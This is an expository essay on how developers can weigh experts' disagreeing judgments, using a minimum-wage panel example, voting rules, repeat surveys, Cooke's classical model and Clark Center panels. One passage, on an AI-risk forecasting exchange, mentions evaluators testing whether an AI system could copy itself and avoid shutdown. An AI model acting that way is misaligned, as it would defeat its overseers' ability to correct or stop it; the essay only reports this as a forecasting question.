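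Suppose three jurors rate one recommendation 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and all rate another 0.6. The first has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.60 against 0.55. After choosing the jury's makeup, a developer still has to decide how much one juror's strong objection should count.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different people's values may not be comparable. Multiplying the values helps, according to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), because doubling all of one juror's scores then doesn't change which response comes first. Ranking the responses avoids numerical values, but the winner can then depend on the voting rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options and three standard rules each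 put a different option first.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, tested four voting rules on juries of 30 simulated people with values meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules selected the same response in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, the rules selected the same response on only one of three questions. The voting rule mattered more on the mixed juries, but three questions and simulated jurors can't show how often the choice of rule would change the result with real experts.

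Freedman also proposes keeping only the jurors recruited in the last ω rounds of data collection, so that the jury keeps up with changing opinions. If the population's values move by at most δ per round, outdated jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the jury's error, or 2δ when ω is five. A smaller ω reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors. A developer with only forty economists to draw on would do better to ask the same people again, especially after an important new study.

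## How to tell reasonable disagreement from noise

Twelve of the forty economists oppose the minimum-wage rise, and two of them may have misread the proposal. Developers who want one best answer treat all twelve as probably mistaken, while perspectivists keep all twelve answers. Both groups need a way to tell a considered objection from a misreading before they can justify their choice.

Noise is disagreement that comes from slips, misreading, fatigue or chance, and it would disappear if people looked again carefully. Reasonable disagreement remains among competent, informed people who have considered the question carefully. Researchers can't observe the difference directly, so they ask people the same question again, ask for their reasons, give them more context, or have them argue with each other.

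### Where disagreement comes from

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) observes that most methods for handling noisy labels correct errors without modelling their causes. But the remedy depends on the cause. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the item being judged, how the task presents it, and the people judging it. They also separate systematic variation, which follows a pattern that a model can learn, from random variation. The table shows how these causes could affect answers to "The government should raise the minimum wage by 10 percent".

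| Source | What could divide the economists | Same answer a month later? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The proposal doesn't mention small firms, so each economist makes an assumption about them | Usually |
| Item | The evidence is thin, and some economists could go either way | Often not |
| Task | "Should" leads some to judge only the economics and others the politics too | Usually |
| Task | The question comes at the end of a long survey | Often not |
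| Annotator | Economists differ in their values or research methods | Usually |
| Annotator | An economist ticks the wrong box | Rarely |

Systematic disagreement isn't always reasonable disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Venezuelan image labellers whose "errors" arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. A model could have learned this pattern, but a better translation would have removed it.

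Wording can also change what people think they are judging. In an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than that it had the features the code banned. An economist may likewise agree that raising the minimum wage would reduce employment but hesitate to say that the government should reject the increase.

### Asking the same question twice

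Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had online workers judge 50 items in each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and judge them again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds changed their answers 26 percent of the time, and two different people disagreed 33 percent of the time, so individual inconsistency alone could account for most of the disagreement. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier annotators, so these cases were unusually hard. Economists may be more consistent on questions they have studied for years.

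The researchers hoped to use the two figures to work out why people disagree. If people stick to their own answers but differ from each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On two of the four tasks, the two agreed with each other little more than chance would predict, and their final labels had no significant relation to the two figures. On this evidence, repeated answers can show how much people waver but not the reason for it.

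Accounting for how often people depart from their own usual answer can improve an estimate of how many people hold a view. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked many times. It then estimates the probability that any single answer differs from that label. Because this method compares people with themselves, rather than with an inferred consensus as Dawid and Skene's method does, it doesn't penalize a consistent dissenter.

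In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, a share s of the panel has "no" as its primary label, and everybody slips with probability e. The observed share of "no" answers is then

observed = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e, so s = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 30 percent of the panel answer "no" and the slip rate is 10 percent, the stable share is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 25 percent. On a panel of forty, that means ten real dissenters. One of them slips and answers "yes", and three of the thirty supporters slip and answer "no", so the panel gives twelve "no" answers.

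The slip rate, e, can be estimated from the repeated questions. If slips are independent, a person gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − e)² + e². The workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' study repeated 74 percent of their answers about offensive messages, which implies a slip rate of about 15 percent. At that rate, correcting for slips would reduce an observed 30 percent share of answers to 21 percent.

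Much disagreement can remain after the correction. For a popular set of online comments rated for toxicity, developers had reported scores of 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that always matched the combined label would score only 0.73 against people's primary labels. The correction made little difference for object recognition, where people mostly agree. A clearer definition may not settle the toxicity disputes. The researchers cite a study in which defining hate speech for annotators did little to improve their agreement.

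A panel of forty is also a small sample of the profession. If 30 percent answer "no", the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.8 to correct for slips raises it to 9 points. The stable share among all economists could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 43 percent, even if the panel is a random sample and the developer knows the slip rate exactly.

Asking everyone twice makes it easier to tell which individuals really disagree. If 10 percent of answers are slips, only nine of the twelve economists who answered "no" are real dissenters. But an economist who answers "no" both times has a 96 percent chance of being one.

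However, an economist who misreads the proposal the same way twice will look like a stable dissenter, and one who changes position because of a new study will look careless. A short gap between the two rounds leaves less time for new studies to change people's positions, but it lets people answer from memory.

Some researchers instead check for carelessness with control questions that should have only one reasonable answer. Such questions are hard to find. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) describes a study that used 12 sentence pairs as controls because earlier annotators had all agreed on them, but the new annotators disagreed about those too.

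### Asking for reasons

An explanation can reveal a misreading that repetition would miss. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators give each of 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI one or more labels and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, all four judged whether each of the 1,933 anonymized explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.

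The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per sentence pair.

In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each advertising insert, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. That person later rejected the explanation, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation, so the developer would have kept the label if it had relied on their approval.

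Requiring at least two of the other three annotators to approve each explanation raised agreement further, to 0.69, but this is a majority vote. On an economics panel, it would let economists from a large school of thought remove a small school's arguments. The self-check avoids that problem but relies on people admitting mistakes, which a well-known economist may find harder than an anonymous student. Seeing the other explanations could also lead someone to abandon a good answer that nobody else had given.

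The self-check took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 hours for the original labels and explanations. Developers don't always use the results. Leonardelli and colleagues used only the first round of this dataset in the LeWiDi-2025 competition. In the full dataset, annotators later failed to endorse about 11 percent of the answers they had explained, so some of what the competing teams tried to predict was probably noise.

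Explanations can also reveal differences behind identical answers, as Autor's comments on three "uncertain" votes did. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13 percent of its data.

### More people and more context

According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected judgments from 50 people on each of nearly 500 sentence pairs to test whether disagreement would fade. It persisted as they added people and varied how much surrounding text they showed.

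Their participants answered on a sliding scale, so the researchers could see how the ratings were distributed. Random error should scatter ratings around one point, but on about a fifth of the pairs, two clusters fitted the ratings better than one. Economists' estimates of job losses could be tested in the same way. One broad cluster around 1 percent would suggest shared uncertainty, while clusters at 0 and 3 percent would suggest two schools of thought. But two clusters could also mean that the question can be read in two ways, so the developer would still need to know the economists' reasons.

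*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* provides further evidence that people can disagree without being unsure. Annotators could choose several labels but chose only one in 83 percent of their responses, so much of the variation came from people who each had a clear view.

For a policy question, the extra context would be a briefing on the current minimum wage, any exemptions and the main studies. If opposition fell from twelve economists to five after the economists read it, missing information probably explains much of the original disagreement. But a one-sided briefing could have the same effect, so economists from both sides should approve the text first.

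### Letting experts argue

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire privately, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity lets them change position more easily and makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague.

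Convergence in a Delphi study can still mislead, as it can in adjudication. An economist who moves towards the group may have found a mistake or just disliked being the outlier, so the coordinator should ask why they moved.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer exchange that the Forecasting Research Institute organized in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization does not recover. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median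 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their views barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of that movement came from outside the exchange, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of convergence, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

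The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Suppose one economist is 80 percent sure that a law destroyed jobs and another is 20 percent sure. Both say that a planned study would move them to 90 percent if it finds job losses and to 10 percent if it doesn't. They disagree about what the study will find but agree about what it would mean, so either result will bring their estimates together.

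The researchers found few such questions about AI risk. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median sceptic put the probability at 30 percent and the median concerned participant at 40 percent. The groups looked further apart on the original question because the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period.

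The exchange makes it unlikely that the gap came from carelessness or ignorance of the other side's case. It doesn't show that both groups were reasonable, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that motives unrelated to the evidence could have contributed. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, which could reflect sensible trust in well-informed colleagues or simple loyalty. The researchers also chose people who strongly disagreed, so a typical group of AI experts might converge more.

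*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes similar outcomes among scholars who have worked with their opponents. About 34 percent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more precise without either one winning.

### Which part of a forecast economists dispute

A developer can sometimes find the source of a disagreement without getting anyone to change their mind. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later study from the institute and several universities, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about 60 economists, along with other groups, to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. The economists estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030 and gave forecasts for each case.

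Two economists who forecast growth of 2.1 and 2.5 percent might agree that growth will be 3 percent with rapid AI progress and 2 percent without it. They would then differ only because one thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance and the other a 50 percent chance. Or they might agree on the chance of rapid progress but disagree about its effect on growth. We can distinguish these cases using conditional forecasts, but not using a single forecast from each economist.

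The researchers combined every economist's range of possible outcomes and split the total variance by source. For GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about the economy at a given level of AI progress made up 16.1 percent of the variance, and disagreement about AI progress itself made up 0.3 percent. Almost all the rest was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. More evidence about how fast AI is improving would therefore do little to reduce disagreement between these forecasts.

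These numbers don't separate the two kinds of disagreement cleanly. Economists who imagined different abilities under the label "rapid progress" would seem to disagree about economics even if they didn't. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate cases, so disagreement about which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about effects. By a rough estimate from the published quartiles, the merger accounts for only about 2 percent of the total variance, too little to change the conclusion. In a separate survey in February 2026, respondents thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

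Karger and colleagues found only modest differences between the economists' and the public's forecasts of growth and labour-force participation, but the two groups' policy preferences differed far more. Only 13.7 percent of the economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. Values may explain some of this gap, but the economists could also have worried about costs the survey didn't measure.

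### Can both sides be reasonable?

The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that careful, fair-minded people will often disagree, for reasons he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, people can weigh the same considerations differently, and many concepts are vague. People's experiences also shape their judgment, there may be good moral reasons on both sides, and no society can realize every value at once. Rawls distinguished these causes from prejudice and self-interest, which also produce disagreement but don't make it reasonable.

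Some philosophers think that when two equally reliable people learn that they disagree, both should become less confident. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less sure of their own answer, because neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that people who consider each other equally reliable should expect, before hearing the details of a dispute, that each is equally likely to be right if they disagree, and that the disagreement alone should not change that estimate.

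Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), arguing that whether someone should hold their position depends on which conclusion the evidence supports. If one economist has assessed the studies correctly and an equally qualified colleague has not, the first can be justified in standing firm. But both may feel equally sure that they are right.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's mathematical result that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they started with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. But it also notes that the assumption of identical starting points is problematic. Economists trained in different traditions, for example, may well start with different expectations about how labour markets work.

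Elga's account allows for lasting disputes. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions, so they may not consider each other equally reliable on the subject. Economists who disagree about minimum wages may also disagree about which research methods to trust. A developer shouldn't conclude from a lasting dispute that either side is ignoring evidence.

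The philosophical debate matters for collecting data. Suppose 24 economists think a policy has an 80 percent chance of reducing unemployment and 16 think it has a 30 percent chance. If they all give everyone's view equal weight and report the average, all 40 will answer 60 percent. The disagreement disappears from the data even though nobody has learned anything new about unemployment. This is another reason to keep the answers experts gave before seeing anyone else's.

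### Dissent that someone pays for

An economist whose income depends on a conclusion may give the same answer every time, defend it fluently, and never concede in an argument. Repeating the question, asking for an explanation, and holding a debate would all make the economist's answer look like reasonable disagreement.

Research on tobacco shows how large the effect can be. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, and authors with links to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those.

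Suppose restaurant chains fund ten of the forty economists, and eight of those ten oppose the minimum-wage rise, compared with four of the other thirty. Leaving out the funded economists would cut the opposing share from 30 to 13 percent. Leaving them out would be right if the money had changed their answers, but the chains may have chosen economists who already opposed minimum wages. In that case their views would be sincere, but the funding would still have made those views more common on the panel than in the profession.

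Votes alone can't separate these explanations. It helps to know what the economists said before they received the money, and whether they apply the same standard of evidence to studies on both sides. Developers should store funding details with each answer and report results with and without funded experts. A funded economist's argument still deserves an answer on its merits, because a conflict of interest is a reason to trust someone's word less but doesn't make a calculation wrong. Unfunded experts can also have motives that are harder to disclose, such as loyalty to a party or to their own published work.

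### A procedure for policy questions

*Why They Disagree* analyses disputes about AI risk by separating their definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A developer can treat policy questions in a similar way, with forecasts kept apart because later events can test them. For the minimum-wage proposal, the steps could be:

1. **Wording.** Ask a few economists to restate the proposal in their own words, and revise it until their versions match. It might become "The national minimum wage should rise by 10 percent in January, with no new exemptions."
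2. **Facts.** Ask what the last rise did to teenage employment, and which evidence each economist relies on.
3. **Forecasts.** Ask what teenage employment will be in two years if the rise goes ahead, and what it will be if it doesn't.
4. **Values.** Ask for the largest fall in teenage employment that each economist would accept in return for the higher pay.
5. **Recommendation.** Ask for an overall answer with a reason, a confidence level and any financial interests. Collect all these answers privately.
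6. **Second look.** A month later, repeat the questions, then show everyone the anonymous reasons and ask whether they still accept their own.
7. **Exchange.** Let economists who still disagree about facts or forecasts argue and look for cruxes. Record their answers before and after, and why anyone changed.

The separate answers also help catch mistakes. An economist who expects a 1 percent fall in teenage employment and would accept a 2 percent fall should usually support the rise. If that economist opposes it, the developer should ask why. The economist may have made a slip, or may have a reason the questions didn't cover, such as an objection to governments setting wages at all.

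When experts still disagree about a forecast, the developer can score their answers once the results arrive, though only for the policy that the government actually chooses. For disputed facts, the data should keep the spread of answers together with any crux that could narrow it. It should record value judgments separately, so that an official can see which recommendation follows from their own priorities.

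Suppose the procedure confirms that two of the twelve opponents had misread the proposal and now support it. The soft label changes from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.55, 0.2, 0.25). The developer also knows which of the remaining opponents expect large job losses, and can ask them again if a convincing study later finds that the losses are small.

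## Who counts as an expert

Careful questioning can remove misreadings from the forty economists' answers, but it can't show that they were the right people to ask. A different panel might split differently, even if everyone on both panels had thought hard about minimum wages. Whoever picks the panel therefore helps decide which distribution a model learns.

### Five ways to choose a panel

Developers can choose experts by their training, research, reputation, practical experience or test results. Each criterion works well in some settings and badly in others.

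| Criterion | Where it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Excluding people without basic training | An auction theorist holds the same doctorate as a labour economist |
| Publications and citations | Finding people who know current research | Critics also cite famous mistakes, and new researchers have few citations |
| Peer nomination | Small fields whose members know each other's work | Members nominate friends and people from their own school of thought |
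| Practical experience | Work with quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting | An employer sees jobs cut at one firm but not the workers hired elsewhere |
| Tested performance | Repeated forecasts with known outcomes | Many policy questions never get a clear answer |

Credentials also don't capture a distinction that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, such as estimating the effect of a wage law, while people with only interactional expertise can discuss that work competently but can't do it. Collins, who had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, answered written questions about their field alongside a real physicist. Nine physicists compared the unnamed answers. Seven couldn't tell which were the physicist's, and two thought Collins was the physicist.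 A good economics journalist might do as well in a similar test on economics, and could help write the panel's questions. But the journalist's estimate of job losses would mostly repeat what economists had said.

Some people have contributory expertise without a degree. Collins and Evans cite Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive rain fell after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Government scientists fenced in sheep to test a treatment for the contaminated ground. The farmers warned that hill sheep would do badly in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment. But the farmers were experts on only part of the problem, because they knew about sheep and not about radioactive caesium.

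Reputation is a weak guide to accuracy. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict how well 15 ways of motivating online workers would work. The average forecast was good, but academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate than the others. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues found that experts largely agreed on which colleagues would do best on a set of test questions, but these rankings predicted the scores poorly.

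Philip Tetlock tested experts over a much longer period, analysing about 28,000 forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). They did worse than simple statistical rules, and specialists were barely more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who applied one big theory, and the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to do worse. The economist Bryan Caplan replied that Tetlock had left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have easily beaten the public. The study is a good reason not to select forecasters by fame, but it gives little support for replacing labour economists with random members of the public.

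An official without economics training can't check most of this directly. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: how well each argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what independent judges think of each one's competence, what interests or biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. A novice who can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether the eclipse happens. The number of experts who agree is weaker evidence than it seems, because those who would agree with a leader whatever the leader said add none.

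### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model, which Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), turns a track record into weights. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and food poisoning, among other subjects. It works as follows:

1. The analyst finds seed questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives three numbers for every seed question and every question of real interest: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.
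3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration and information on the seed questions.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.
5. The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions on the real questions.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth should fall into these intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If s is the shares actually observed over N seed questions, the calibration score is

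C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × KL(s‖p))

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten seed questions. The truth falls outside Ana's range twice, once on each side, and the other eight true values are split evenly around her median. This gives s = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and a calibration score of 0.83. Ben is overconfident, and the truth falls outside his range six times, so s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and his score is 0.002.

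Ana could have done well by giving very wide ranges. The information score discourages this by measuring how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. For one question it is Σ pₖ log(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the share of all plausible values that lies in interval k. If any value from 0 to 100 is plausible, Ana's answer of 10, 40 and 80 scores 0.13, and Ben's narrower 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16. If these are also their averages over all the seed questions, Ben's answers are about nine times as informative. Ana still gets 98 percent of the weight because calibration scores vary far more than information scores, and with a cutoff of 0.05, Ben gets no weight.

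Overconfidence like Ben's is common. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviewed 33 studies done since 2006. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05.

Colson and Cooke also tested whether the weights improve on a simple average. They set the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest, using calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They scored higher because their forecasts were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated, so someone who mainly fears being surprised might still prefer equal weights. Robert Clemen had earlier tested 14 studies by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found no significant advantage for performance weights.

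Seed questions are hard to find for policy. They have to come from the experts' own field, because general-knowledge questions don't predict performance there. For minimum wages, an analyst could ask about employment figures that a statistical office will publish next month, but that would test knowledge of the data rather than judgment about causes. The effect of an earlier rise would be a better test, but nobody knows the true figure. The results of unpublished randomized trials are the closest substitute, since they estimate causal effects. But a trial of wage subsidies in one city might not test the skills an economist needs to judge a national minimum wage, and its result is also uncertain.

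Performance weights therefore suit the forecasting part of the minimum-wage question. They shouldn't carry over to the recommendation, because no seed questions have correct answers about how much lost work is acceptable in return for higher pay.

### How the Clark Center chooses its panels

The University of Chicago's Clark Center, the best-known source of economists' policy views, selects people by position instead. The center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), started its US panel in 2011 and later added European and finance panels. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the members as senior faculty at the most elite research universities. The US panel drew equally on seven economics departments: Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the organizers chose members for their policy expertise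 and for geographic and political diversity.

The European panel started with a broader base of 50 economists from 27 institutions, according to Chicago Booth. But the three panels together are still concentrated at a few universities. The Clark Center's *Panelists* page lists about 130 active members, and about half, including 15 at Chicago, work at the seven universities of the original US panel, counting business schools and Stanford's Hoover Institution.

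Elite departments are a reasonable place to find people who know the research, but they are a poor sample of the profession, which also includes economists at central banks, labour ministries, trade unions and less famous universities. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of proposed laws, recruits more widely. CBO's *Panels of Advisers* says the agency seeks varied perspectives and includes economists with experience in business, government and the Federal Reserve. Its economic advisers generally serve two-year terms, so membership can change more often than it would without fixed terms.

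Clark Center panellists vote on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The centre publishes results with and without weighting by confidence. Weighting can change which answer leads. If the twenty economists who support the minimum-wage rise each report a confidence of 5 and the twelve who oppose it each report 9, the weighted totals are 100 for and 108 against.

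That would be an improvement if confidence tracked knowledge, and to some extent it does. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists in a question's subject reported 0.68 points more confidence than other panellists with similar backgrounds. But economists with doctorates from Chicago reported 1.51 points more than those with doctorates from Berkeley, and people who had worked in Washington reported 0.49 points more than people who hadn't. A confidence-weighted vote therefore partly weights people by where they trained and worked. pstblog (2016) found weaker differences between schools in a later set of 7,024 votes, but didn't test whether they were significant. It also found that panellists were more confident when they answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", so weighting by confidence gives strong opinions extra influence.

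A panellist can abstain by answering "uncertain", choosing "no opinion" or not replying, and a dataset that merges these responses would mix up doubt, lack of expertise and lack of time. Gordon and Dahl found that failure to reply was unrelated to the type of question, which suggests that those panellists were busy rather than unsure. Leaving out abstentions also changes the result. Of the forty economists, 20 support the rise, which is 50 percent of the panel but 63 percent of those who took a side. On the Clark Center's panel, men were about 8 percentage points less likely than women to answer "uncertain" or "no opinion", so dropping those answers would give men more influence on the result.

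### Does ideology explain economists' answers?

If economists answer according to their politics, a panel's split will depend on how many members it has from each side. Gordon and Dahl looked for signs of political answering in the US panel's responses to its first 80 questions. Only 6 percent of responses opposed the consensus, and they found no sizeable groups of like-minded economists. They also counted how often each panellist gave the free-market answer to questions on which a free-market economist and an interventionist should differ. The counts varied no more than they would by chance.

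Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, which analysed the same panel after it had answered nearly 200 questions. They used principal components analysis, which finds the line along which people's answers differ most. Economists at the free-market end favoured school vouchers and doubted the value of the 2009 US stimulus, while those at the other end held the opposite views. This line explained 10 to 12 percent of the variation in answers, more than the equivalent line did in any of 1,000 randomly shuffled versions of the data. Economists with Republican or other right-wing affiliations were further towards the free-market end, though there were only five of them. Faculty at Chicago, Stanford and Yale were also closer to that end than faculty at the other four universities.

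The findings conflict partly because the methods differ. If forty economists were spaced evenly from the most interventionist to the most free-market, a search for separate camps would find none, yet an economist's position would predict many of their votes. Gordon and Dahl's count of free-market answers could have detected this pattern, but they had fewer questions. The later study is therefore better evidence on whether ideology matters at all, though both suggest that it doesn't divide the panel into hostile camps.

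The 10 to 12 percent figure is also an average that includes many questions with no obvious political side. Van Gunten and colleagues list minimum-wage questions among those most closely tied to the line, so the panel's political balance probably matters more for the forty economists' question than for most. They also criticize the survey for including "softball" questions with textbook answers, such as the disadvantages of a gold standard. Adding more softball questions would raise the measured consensus without changing anyone's views.

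Economists' political leanings are also correlated with their published findings. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, trained a model to predict economists' leanings from phrases in their articles, then compared the predictions with the effects the economists had estimated. The most left-wing estimate of how much top earners respond to taxes implied a best top tax rate of 84 percent, while the most right-wing estimate implied a stronger response and a best rate of 58 percent. The correlation doesn't show that politics distorted the estimates, since economists may also adjust their politics to fit what they find.

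In *Who said or what said*, Javdani and Chang (2023) tested whether economists' agreement with a statement depends on who they think said it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to judge 15 statements by prominent economists, and randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one or nobody. Replacing the mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 7.3 percent, and removing the name lowered it by 11.3 percent. Yet 82 percent of the participants said people should judge a statement only by its content.

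Javdani and Chang conclude that economists have both an ideological bias and a bias towards authority. The averages better support the bias towards authority, because an unorthodox name did better than no name. If economists mainly disliked unorthodox thinkers, it should have done worse. Ideology may still influence particular groups, since in a 2019 version of the paper they report that the effects differed substantially with the economists' political orientation.

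Gordon and Dahl's sample has been criticized as tiny and unrepresentative, but their finding that economists largely agree and the finding that famous names sway economists could both be right. If all forty economists on a panel trust the same famous names, they will lean the same way and appear to have reached a consensus. Changing who is on the panel won't reveal a bias that nearly everyone in the profession shares. Developers should at least leave the names of supporters and opponents out of the propositions they ask experts to judge.

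### How inclusion rules and wording change the result

Studies of climate scientists show how much a reported consensus can change depending on who is included. Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, asked 3,146 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. Overall, 82 percent said yes. Among the 77 climatologists who published mostly on climate change, 75 (97 percent) said yes.

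Measured agreement also depends on which papers are counted. For *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), Cook and colleagues read 11,944 abstracts. About 33 percent endorsed human-caused warming, fewer than 1 percent rejected it, and about 66 percent took no position. The consensus is 33 percent if all the abstracts count and 97 percent if only those that took a position do. The second figure is the better measure, because someone writing about ocean chemistry has little reason to restate the cause of warming. When authors rated their own full papers, they rated only about 36 percent as taking no position.

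A narrow rule based on publication could hide dissent if journals refused to publish dissenters. The researcher should be able to defend the rule without knowing how the people it admits will answer. In climate science, the choice of rule hardly affects the conclusion, since a large majority accepts human influence whether the figure is 82 or 97 percent. On a panel as divided as the forty economists, a similar change of membership could change which answer is most common.

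Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness, because most of the people invited don't reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey that got 2,778 responses, about 15 percent of the researchers contacted. People with strong views about AI risk may have been more or less likely to answer than others. The possible error is large. If 100 economists had been invited, only the forty had replied, and twelve of those opposed the minimum-wage rise, then between 12 and 72 percent of all those invited could oppose it.

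The AI researchers' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. One group was asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When another group was asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. The median researcher also gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group gave 10 percent when the question specified that humans had failed to control the AI, although adding that condition can't make the outcome more likely.

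Three years of rapid progress have made the 2023 forecasts out of date, but surveys of economists could have the same problem with wording. A developer should randomly assign panel members differently worded versions of a proposition and report how much the answers differ. If "raise the minimum wage by 10 percent" and "raise the minimum wage from $10 to $11" get different answers, some of the measured disagreement comes from the survey's wording.

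### Whose question is it?

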